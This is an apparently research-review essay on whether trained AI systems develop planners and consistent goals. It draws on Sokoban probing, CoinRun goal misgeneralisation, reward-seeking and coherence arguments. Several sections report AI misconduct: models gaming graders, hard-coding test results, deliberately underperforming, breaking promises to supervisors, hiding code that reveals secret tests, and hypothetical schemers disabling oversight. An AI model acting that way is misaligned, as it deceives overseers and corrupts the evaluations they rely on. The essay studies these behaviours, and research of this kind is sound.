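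Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the player or the box towards the long one. Editing the player's route worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and editing the box's route worked in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar strength in random directions worked in at most about a third of cases.

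When the network had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes it stored became better predictions of what it later did. It began to benefit from pauses at about the same point in training as it began to store routes. A network that relied only on fixed reactions would have no obvious use for the extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on a very similar network, using thousands of positions from difficult levels. Their probe predicted the boxes' movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their edits changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. Many of the failed edits were for pushes that would have trapped the box, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked. Editing the player's route worked only 7% of the time, far less than in Bush's simpler levels.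 Perhaps on hard levels the player's route mostly follows from the plan for the boxes, so an edit to the route alone tends not to last.

The researchers also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level and returns to where it started, even though every step lowers its score. The network's stored plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles and raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. Much of the gain came from levels where the network would otherwise have pushed the first box too soon. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those networks replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training had apparently rewarded the network for taking extra time to plan.

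It is less clear whether this is search. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored estimate of how good each plan was and couldn't find one. The levels where the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones where a standard search program has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network uses heuristics to improve a single plan rather than generating several and picking the best.

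In a later study of the network's connections, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that some connections encode how each action changes a position on the grid, which is part of a world model. The network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. Where a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, and the network can then extend another route instead. This is a form of backtracking. The network generates partial plans, predicts where they lead and discards the ones that fail, so it does most of what the definition of internal search requires, but a ranking of complete plans by an objective is missing.

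This planner is also narrowly tied to the rules of its game. Its connections encode steps on a square grid. If the rules changed so that the player pulled boxes or jumped over them, the same connections would extend routes that no longer worked.

The result is also awkward for Ruthenis because the network learned to plan from a single ruleset. Boxes, walls and targets behaved the same way in all 900,000 training levels. Sokoban seems to have favoured planning because it has too many possible mazes to memorise and because mistakes are permanent. Training on his thousand games might still produce something more general, but none of these studies varied the rules, so they can't show whether it would.

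### Are language models lookup tables?

Training on chess or Sokoban may be unusually likely to produce look-ahead. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, where the benefit of planning is less obvious. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models selected a rhyme word before writing the line that ended with it. This representation of a future state affected the words in between. But the rhyme could have come directly from a familiar association. The process would be search only if the model predicted how lines with different endings would turn out and chose between them.

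Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* cites Anthropic's work on internal circuits as proof that a language model isn't a giant lookup table. The circuits do show that a model combines stored features, which a lookup table can't do. But these combinations may still be a bag of heuristics, as they are when models do arithmetic.

Cunningham's draft essay *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* states the opposite view bluntly. It holds that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A model can still do a rare task if it breaks into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia. Long tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain a rare part. If each part had a 2% chance of being rare, a task with ten parts would have an 82% chance of containing no rare parts, and a task with a hundred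 parts would have only a 13% chance.

Cunningham's test case is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. He expects a typical person to be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, and a typical language model to be far better at chess. This is the same kind of test as the thousand-and-first game, and a fair one. But a large drop wouldn't prove that a model was looking things up, since a planner can also do badly at first, as in Pong with reversed controls. An experimenter would have to check whether the model improved after being shown the new rules. The theory also needs a measure of "sufficiently similar" that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded, because otherwise any success would count as evidence that the task was similar enough.

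A more detailed version of the idea circulated among alignment researchers in 2026. In this version, a language model is an enormous collection of shallow circuits, each able to do a short calculation, whose outputs can feed into one another. This was meant to explain why language models had become far more capable than people in 2019 would have expected without turning into relentless optimisers. The proposed reason is that the model does only a limited number of calculations in a row before it has to produce a *token*, a word or piece of a word, and that a token carries very little information to the next round. Even with 100,000 possible tokens, one token holds at most about 17 bits.

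Critics replied that the next round receives more than the token. Through *attention*, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier parts of a text, the model can also use the internal results it calculated at earlier tokens. A rhyme word chosen at the end of one line can therefore affect the whole next line before the word appears in the text.

Attention has the same limit seen in Othello-GPT. A layer can use only what earlier layers produced, even at previous tokens. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each stage of a plan takes 30. It can complete three stages, over any number of tokens, but the fourth would need results from layer 90, which leaves only ten layers. To continue, the model has to output intermediate results as tokens, which are then processed from the first layer. The Sokoban network doesn't have this limit because it feeds its last layer back into its first.

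The critics are right that much more than 17 bits passes from one token to the next, but the lookup-table account is still right that a transformer can't think silently indefinitely. Critics also pointed out that people plan despite having a small short-term memory and relying heavily on shallow habits. People get around the memory limit partly by using paper.

### Searching on the page

Language models that write out their reasoning also search. A model can list three ways to fix a program, predict what each would do, notice that two would break something else, and choose the third. All the parts of the search are in the text for anyone to read. Bush and colleagues see a similarity between how their Sokoban network revises its routes and how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by trial and error to reason in writing, stops and corrects itself.

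If the text counts as part of the system, a model that works like this is an optimiser as defined here, even if no single pass through its layers contains a search. The circuits could all be heuristics, with one generating an option, another predicting a likely result, and another detecting that a result is bad. Ruthenis allowed for this when he suggested that agency might be a collection of heuristics for building models and making plans.

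The written comparison has to affect the answer, though, and it may not if the model settled on the answer in its first pass. Researchers can check this much as they did in Sokoban, by changing a step in the written plan and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. It also matters whether the model tests its options by acting or by predicting. A coding model that runs one attempt after another until the tests pass is acting, like *E. coli*, whereas a model that works out beforehand which attempt would fail is predicting. The proponent of the shallow-circuit account thought that models mostly did something closer to acting, moving from one strategy to the next and making little use of what had gone wrong.

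Written search applies more widely than the Sokoban planner. Connections that encode steps on a grid are useful only on a grid, but a model can write down the rules of almost any game and reason about them in the same way, by listing, predicting and comparing. Written search is the closest thing researchers have found so far to the general procedure that Ruthenis had in mind. But it usually gets its goal from the request, so a model could search very well under many rulesets and still have no goal that carries over from one request to the next.

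## Which goal a trained system ends up with

A system that searches for plans has to rank them by something. Ruthenis expects it to rank them by success in training, or something close to that, and to keep doing so in new settings. But training only compares scores. If two goals lead to the same button presses in every training game, the scores don't favor either one.

A goal is *consistent* with the thousand games if a program that pursued it perfectly would get the top score in all of them. "Reach the door" isn't consistent, because in the tank game the player has to survive for a minute. "Win" is consistent, and so is "raise the number in the corner" if the number always rises when the player does well. Adding a game can only shrink the set of consistent goals. For example, the laboratory could rule out "raise the number in the corner" by adding a game in which the number rises when the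 player is losing.

No game can remove the goal "get the highest score" from the list, since a program that pursued it perfectly would get the highest score in every game. The list also keeps every goal that scoring well helps to achieve. A program with a quite different goal would play just as well if it expected to achieve that goal only by doing well in training. Varied rulesets therefore remove goals tied to doors or red tiles, but not goals tied to the score. They can even count against the intended goal of winning. If one game has a glitch that gives points without a win, a program that pursues points will use the glitch and outscore a program that pursues wins.

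### The coin that moved

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, the platform game that Hilton and colleagues used in their study. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for the coin.

The trained agents competently reached the end of these levels. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

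An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when they had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeats the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since it didn't try to reach the coin and carried on past it.

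When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin, and randomizing more levels helped further. As a rough estimate, an agent that only runs right would miss about 45% of the randomly placed coins, so in training it would lose 0.9% of the possible score (45% of 2%). That loss was apparently enough to change what the agents pursued. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere.

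The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Unless the region was quite large, these agents still used the corner as a guide, even though it no longer always led them to the cheese.

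CoinRun's levels were varied from the start, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level. Training on a thousand rulesets would probably separate goals like these, since few objects or directions would lead to success in all of them. Sometimes, though, nothing in training favours either goal. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its preference for colour over shape must have come from the way the network learns.

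Langosco and colleagues expect that when several goals are consistent with the training rewards, training will favour the one that is easiest to learn, for example because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In a game where only opening chests earned points, they trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys. It learned to collect keys, since each one let it open a chest. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, treating keys as a goal in themselves even though half of them were useless.

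It is less clear that these agents have goals in Ruthenis's sense. Like the network that Hilton and colleagues studied, the CoinRun network estimates how well it will do, and training uses this estimate to judge its choices. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimate was highest near the end of a level and did not change noticeably when a coin was visible. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so if it had guided the agent's actions, the agent should have stopped there. In all 114 cases, the agent ran through the wall and kept going.

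An optimiser chooses actions by ranking their outcomes. This network's actions didn't match its own estimate of success, so "move right" may have been a habit that it combined with skilful dodging. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, using Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a player that reliably walked to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that had memorised a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

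### Does reward become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training usually won't settle on "get the highest score" as a system's goal, even though it always remains on the list. According to a summary of his view in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reward would become a system's goal only under conditions too narrow to apply to powerful future systems.

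In Turner's account, reward during training strengthens the calculations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its calculations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. Later, the robot learns that the button exists and considers pressing it. If it judges plans by how much rubbish ends up in bins, this is a bad plan, because the reward would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. In the same way, a person can know that a drug would be extremely rewarding and refuse it because she doesn't want to become someone who cares mainly about the drug.

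Turner argues that training can select for systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems whose goal is reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to maximise their number of descendants. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with it. If the only way to get reward is to reach the one red object on the screen, training favours systems whose goal is to reach red objects just as much as systems whose goal is reward.

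This reply is weaker when the games vary. Suppose the thousand games come in ten families of a hundred, each with its own kind of prize. A desire for doors would lead to reward in one family, while a desire for reward would do so in all ten. Turner acknowledged that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks. He also pointed out that training would still favour desires for the separate prizes, since the ten together would earn as much as one desire for reward.

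*Shard theory*, which Turner helped develop, predicts such a collection. It holds that a trained system has many separate motivations, or shards. Training strengthens each shard in certain situations, and the shard becomes active in similar ones. The game-playing program might seek doors when it sees platforms and fuel when it sees a tank. Shards are more than a bundle of heuristics because they can use planning. A program seeking a door can predict which route will get it there. Shard theory is therefore compatible with Ruthenis's claim that the system contains machinery for pursuing goals, but not with his claim that all the machinery serves success in training.

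Turner limited his argument to training methods that adjust a network directly after rewards, without planning. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of other methods. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what its training rewards. Another reply is that any very capable system will plan with a model of the world, as people do for important decisions. But such a system could rank its plans by something other than reward, as the robot would if it ranked them by the amount of rubbish in bins.

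Language models raise a different problem for the argument. In 2022, Turner asked why a system would think about reward early in training rather than, say, about the colour of the walls. He has since accepted that a language model is trained on text about reward before anyone starts rewarding it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

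Some experiments give a model direct control over its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model writes an answer and grades it between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. If its answers deserve 0.6 on average, accurate grading gives an average reward of 0.6, while always writing 1 gives a reward of 1 however bad the answers are. The paper reports that the grades became inflated. This is weak evidence about the model's goal, because training would strengthen a simple habit of writing 1 even if the model didn't represent what the grade was for.

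### Different motives, the same record

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* in December 2025 to predict which motivations training will leave in an AI system. The model evaluates each pattern of thought in the system by how much the resulting actions will cause training to keep that pattern. A pattern that leads to high scores gets stronger, and so has more influence after the system's release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, describes several very different motivations that do well by this standard.

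A *fitness-seeker* wants to keep its influence after release, or wants something that leads directly to this, such as reward. A *schemer* has a long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and scores well because influence after release will help it reach that goal. A *kludge* wants several things that happened to correlate with high scores in training. For instance, it might want to flatter users and hard-code expected test results into its programs.

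In the ideal case, all of these produce whichever behaviour scores best in training. If cheating on a test scores higher than solving the problem, they all cheat. They differ after release. According to the follow-up essay, a schemer would seek power over people, for example by disabling oversight or influencing how companies train later models. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, including some that never came up in training. A kludge would probably be bad at any strategy very unlike those it had practised.

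To tell these motivations apart, researchers need situations where they call for different actions. Suppose a model gets a programming task and convincing evidence that nobody will run or grade the program. A kludge might still hard-code the expected test results, whereas a reward-seeker would have no reason to. The test is less useful for detecting schemers, because a schemer that suspected a trick would behave as well as it could.

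Ruthenis's argument about memory suggests that varied training should make kludges less likely. A kludge needs a different set of desires for each family of tasks, while a reward-seeker needs only one goal and the ability to work out what each task rewards. But this ability uses resources too, and a reward-seeker that guesses wrongly about the scoring will do worse than a kludge with the right habits. A schemer also needs only one goal, so the variety of training doesn't help to predict which of the two will result.

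The follow-up essay acknowledges that the model leaves out what may be the main cause of AI motivations, the system's own reflection on what it wants. People's motives depend heavily on culture as well as on what helped their distant ancestors survive. According to the essay, something similar will probably be true of AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with one another. If so, a goal that training produced might not last, even if it was the one Ruthenis predicts.

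### Models that think about the grader

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. It describes how the written reasoning of OpenAI's language model o3 changed during a stage of training that rewarded ability, before any safety training. *Metagaming* means reasoning about scoring or monitoring that goes beyond the task's own scenario. For example, when a test asked the model to report safety readings, its reasoning included speculation that the scoring might depend on certain keywords.

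This part of the model's training included no alignment tasks, yet the share of alignment tests in which it remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on ordinary tests of engineering ability. In the test with the readings, the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just writing more.

The model also reasoned this way more when it had something to gain. In one test, it learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. There was no such increase in a version where scoring below the threshold would prevent its release.

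But thinking about the scoring didn't consistently lead to one kind of action. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers, it reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it started. Safety training had mixed effects. In the test with the readings, it cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing its calculations down. In the test with the threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

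Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's work, change what the model does. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of programming and that users preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described what people and graders wanted, but never how an AI behaved. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured:

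gap = rate of a style when the grader likes it and users don't − rate of the same style when users like it and the grader doesn't

The model must read that the grader likes a style that users dislike. If it read only that the grader liked the style, it might assume that users liked it too and adopt it to please them.

The method resembles the devaluation test on rats, because the researchers change what an action is supposed to bring about without letting the model practise the task. They applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points during one stage of its training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew as training went on. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law, the gap changed comparatively little.

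Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
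|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, had a similar result. So the late version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to score well, at least in situations like these.

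Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The late version might also have absorbed the documents better than the early one, but the researchers examined this and several other explanations and thought none accounted for the results.

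Evidence from other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which tests AI models' abilities. The model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal a task's secret tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In August 2026, METR concluded that the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly interested in how their evaluation's scorer worked. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

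### Goals or tricks

The same behaviour could come from learned tricks. A model that has often earned points by skipping difficult tests may go on skipping them without aiming for points. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* expresses doubt that Anthropic's Opus models are even trying to make a careless judge think the user is satisfied. If they were, it should be possible to get them to act on what that goal implies, which the post reports is nearly impossible. The post instead describes the model as "obeying an overpowering urge".

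A reply there cites the experiment with the invented documents, which answers the narrowest version of this view well. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat by altering the files that checked its programs. On one choice of style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the same model without that training. The documents didn't mention altering files, and a trick for altering them can't determine which style to use. In a second model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

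However, a broader habit would be enough to produce the gap. The model could store what it believes the grader likes and always do that. In the tile example, changing the stored colour would likewise change the network's choices, even though it never compares actions. The gap shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but a model could have a large gap without searching for ways to score well.

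We also can't tell from the gap why the model does what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any mention of reward with long speculation about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and this reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

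### Carrying a goal into a new setting

Even a system that clearly pursued one goal in training would need a way to apply it elsewhere. In the comments under *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Ruthenis argues that a general optimiser must be able to do this, because otherwise it couldn't tell that walking was better than twitching at random. In his Solar System example, a goal about the Earth has to still apply when the model changes from atoms to point masses. He concludes that a goal in mathematics would have some counterpart in the real world.

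The Solar System example is easier than the one he needs. The atoms and the point mass represent the same planet, so there is a right choice of point mass. But for a system trained to prove theorems, there is no single right goal in the physical world. It could end up with the goal of getting more computers to prove theorems with, the goal of getting a proof-checking program that accepts everything, or no goal in the physical world at all. All of these fit its training, where it never had to choose between them.

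Being able to restate a goal also doesn't give a system a reason to pursue it. A chess player can work out what it would mean to trap a real king without wanting to trap one. Ruthenis conceded this about a mathematics engine, but thought it would in some way be correct for the engine to pursue its goal in the real world, because control over the world would let it keep its loss low forever. That reason applies to an engine whose goal is low loss, but not to one whose only goal is to find proofs.

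This part of his argument works best for reward-seekers, and even a reward-seeker's goal becomes unclear outside training. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval the model was pursuing is undefined. The model might try to please whoever is using it, do what a grader would have rewarded, or try to change a number on a company's server. If these goals coincided in training, the scores never favoured one over the others.

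## Do capable models act on one consistent goal?

A system that has a planner and a goal may still do most things from habit. Ruthenis expects the planner to override the habits as the system becomes more capable. Other alignment researchers use economics to argue for a similar view. They say that inconsistent choices waste resources, so training that rewards success should produce systems that choose consistently.

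### The cost of inconsistent choices

Economists represent uncertain prospects as *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries:

1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
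3. *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.

They proved that her preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function U describes them:

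she prefers lottery L to lottery M if and only if E[U(L)] > E[U(M)]

E stands for the probability-weighted average. For example, we can give her best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. If a third outcome is exactly as good to her as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7.

The claim that inconsistent preferences lead to losses comes from *money pumps*, not from the theorem. Suppose somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. After three swaps she has the fruit she started with and is three pence poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar example, quoted in *Consequentialists*, an essay on his views. Someone trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then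 trades the oranges for four apples. Yudkowsky expects training to remove this kind of waste gradually.

According to the essay, inconsistency is harmful even if nobody is trying to exploit it. An animal with one reflex to put things in its mouth and another to spit them out will eat badly. Natural selection favours animals whose reflexes work together, such as hunters that never spend more energy on a chase than the prey is worth.

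This is more believable than a world full of traders using money pumps to exploit inconsistent agents, but Ruthenis's argument needs more. An animal made entirely of well-matched reflexes would be consistent without having a planner. Pressure towards consistency could therefore improve a system's habits without ever replacing them with a planner.

### What the theorems leave open

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence does not entail goal-directed behaviour. Even a robot that only twitches is perfectly coherent if its utility function counts twitches, which is an example of the triviality problem. Coherence implies that a system steers the world toward particular outcomes only if we also assume that the system has preferences about something like the state of the world.

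Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied in 2021 that the arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that already cares somewhat about certain outcomes but pursues them inconsistently loses things it cares about, so it has a reason to make itself more consistent if it can. This doesn't establish how strong the force is, or whether it would act on a system that doesn't care about outcomes.

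The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available strategy, although people often claim that such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, assumes completeness.

Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Suppose a student has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. She prefers law with a £1,000 bonus to law without it, but still has no preference between law with the bonus and music. She can't be indifferent in both comparisons, because music would then have the same utility as both versions of law, and she prefers the version with the bonus. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function describes them.

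Someone with incomplete preferences can protect herself from exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Without this rule, she might swap law with the bonus for music, and then music for law without the bonus. The rule makes her refuse the second swap, so she becomes a musician. She hasn't ended up with anything worse than she could have had, and her preferences are still incomplete.

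One critic answered that there are certainly theorems relevant to coherence, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem stupid. Thornley said he was working on an example. He also thought the definition of "coherence theorem" didn't matter, because the argument's first premise was false under any definition. In a later discussion, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, he reported that he and Shah agree that an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive must maximise expected utility or risk a needlessly bad strategy. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether training would make preferences complete.

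A program that plays Ruthenis's thousand games might not act on one consistent goal. If it seeks doors in platform games and fuel in tank games, it may have no set way to weigh doors against fuel. This doesn't hurt its performance, since it never plays both games at once and so never has to choose between them. Pressure toward a consistent goal would begin when a single task required such a choice, as when an AI agent has to divide one budget between several projects.

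### Two views of hard tasks

Yudkowsky doesn't think coherence needs a special mechanism. He sees it in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself, and in a long piece of arithmetic where each step follows local rules and the conclusion is still true and about numbers. Nothing in the mathematician's head checks each step against every number. He expects training on hard tasks to make the parts of a system work together toward outcomes in the same way, even if imperfectly.

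Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, made the related argument in 2023 that a system that can complete long tasks must repeatedly find ways around unforeseen obstacles and get back on course. He counts this behavior as a kind of wanting, whatever is going on inside the system.

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he thought a system might be very good at science, or at working out what plan would achieve a given result, without pursuing large goals of its own. He also doubted that utility theory had made the kind of successful predictions that would justify so much confidence about future AI. Yudkowsky replied that a plan powerful enough to achieve something very difficult is dangerous even if the system that found it only prints it out.

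Soares's argument seems right about the behaviour, but it doesn't establish where the goal comes from. A coding agent that works around every obstacle until its tests pass is steering towards an outcome that someone else chose. To support the claim that one goal governs everything a system does, we would need to see it steer towards the same outcome when its task changes.

### Consistent answers

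In one respect, language models become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

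They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Because models sometimes change their minds, each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the formula for the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, a model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

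These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of triples, while random answers would produce them in a quarter, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. As models got larger, the value they gave a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes.

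Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued some situations because of what those situations led to. In 20 small scenarios, such as working hard and perhaps getting a promotion, larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better than smaller models' did. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work made promotion less likely. In another test, which asked open questions such as which painting the models would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

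Critics pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than the options themselves. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each outcome in half of the trials, and the method records it as indifferent. The researchers defended this scoring because a person who doesn't care may also pick the first option. The scoring is reasonable for a forced choice, but it means some of the preferences may be weak.

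In other tests, the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or placed the questions within software-engineering material. These tests didn't include a change of persona, and a model playing a different character might rank the outcomes differently.

They also don't show that a model acts on its ranking. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the researchers note that the same model may deny having this preference when asked directly. A reader also objected that the question about the paintings compares two ways of asking for a preference. Agreement between them is a weaker result than the phrase "utility maximisation" suggests.

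The consistency could also come from the text that models learn from. Nearly everything people have written about asteroids and kayaks implies that devastation is worse than a free kayak, so a model that summarises this writing well would give transitive answers even if it had no goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause.

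Later work has moved from stated preferences to decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then calculate which costs would best explain the decision. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing models against the axioms of rational choice, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The paper warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

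### Effort on a given task

Consistent preferences also don't guarantee that a model will try hard. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured effort by comparing what a model achieved with what its abilities allowed. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks from a choice of three to five, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 readings of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2.

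Most of the models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task. When they needed the heights to build something, they often took too few measurements and did much worse. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities on all the tasks. Telling a model to try harder helped only a little.

This seems to be evidence against the idea that goals override habits, at least in models from early 2025. The models had a clear goal and the skill to pursue it, but behaved as if they had a habit of measuring a few times and moving on. The researchers had to exclude models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the results of their own measurements, so the study doesn't cover the kind of model most likely to plan.

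A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that deliberately underperformed in pursuit of some other goal would get one too. A high score would show only that the model worked hard on what it was told to do. Everitt and colleagues point out that people don't always want maximum effort towards a goal. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also tests whether the agent in its grid task can be distracted. The agent coped well when a grid was transformed without becoming harder, and when it had to achieve something else on the way. But its behaviour was affected by things that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task. Such things would influence an agent that habitually heads for whatever looks like a goal, but not a planner that ranks routes only by whether they reach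 the goal.

### When errors disagree

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for signs of a goal in the way models fail. If a capable model consistently pursues the wrong goal, it should make the same mistake again and again. If it is a "hot mess", its mistakes should differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

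error = bias² + variance

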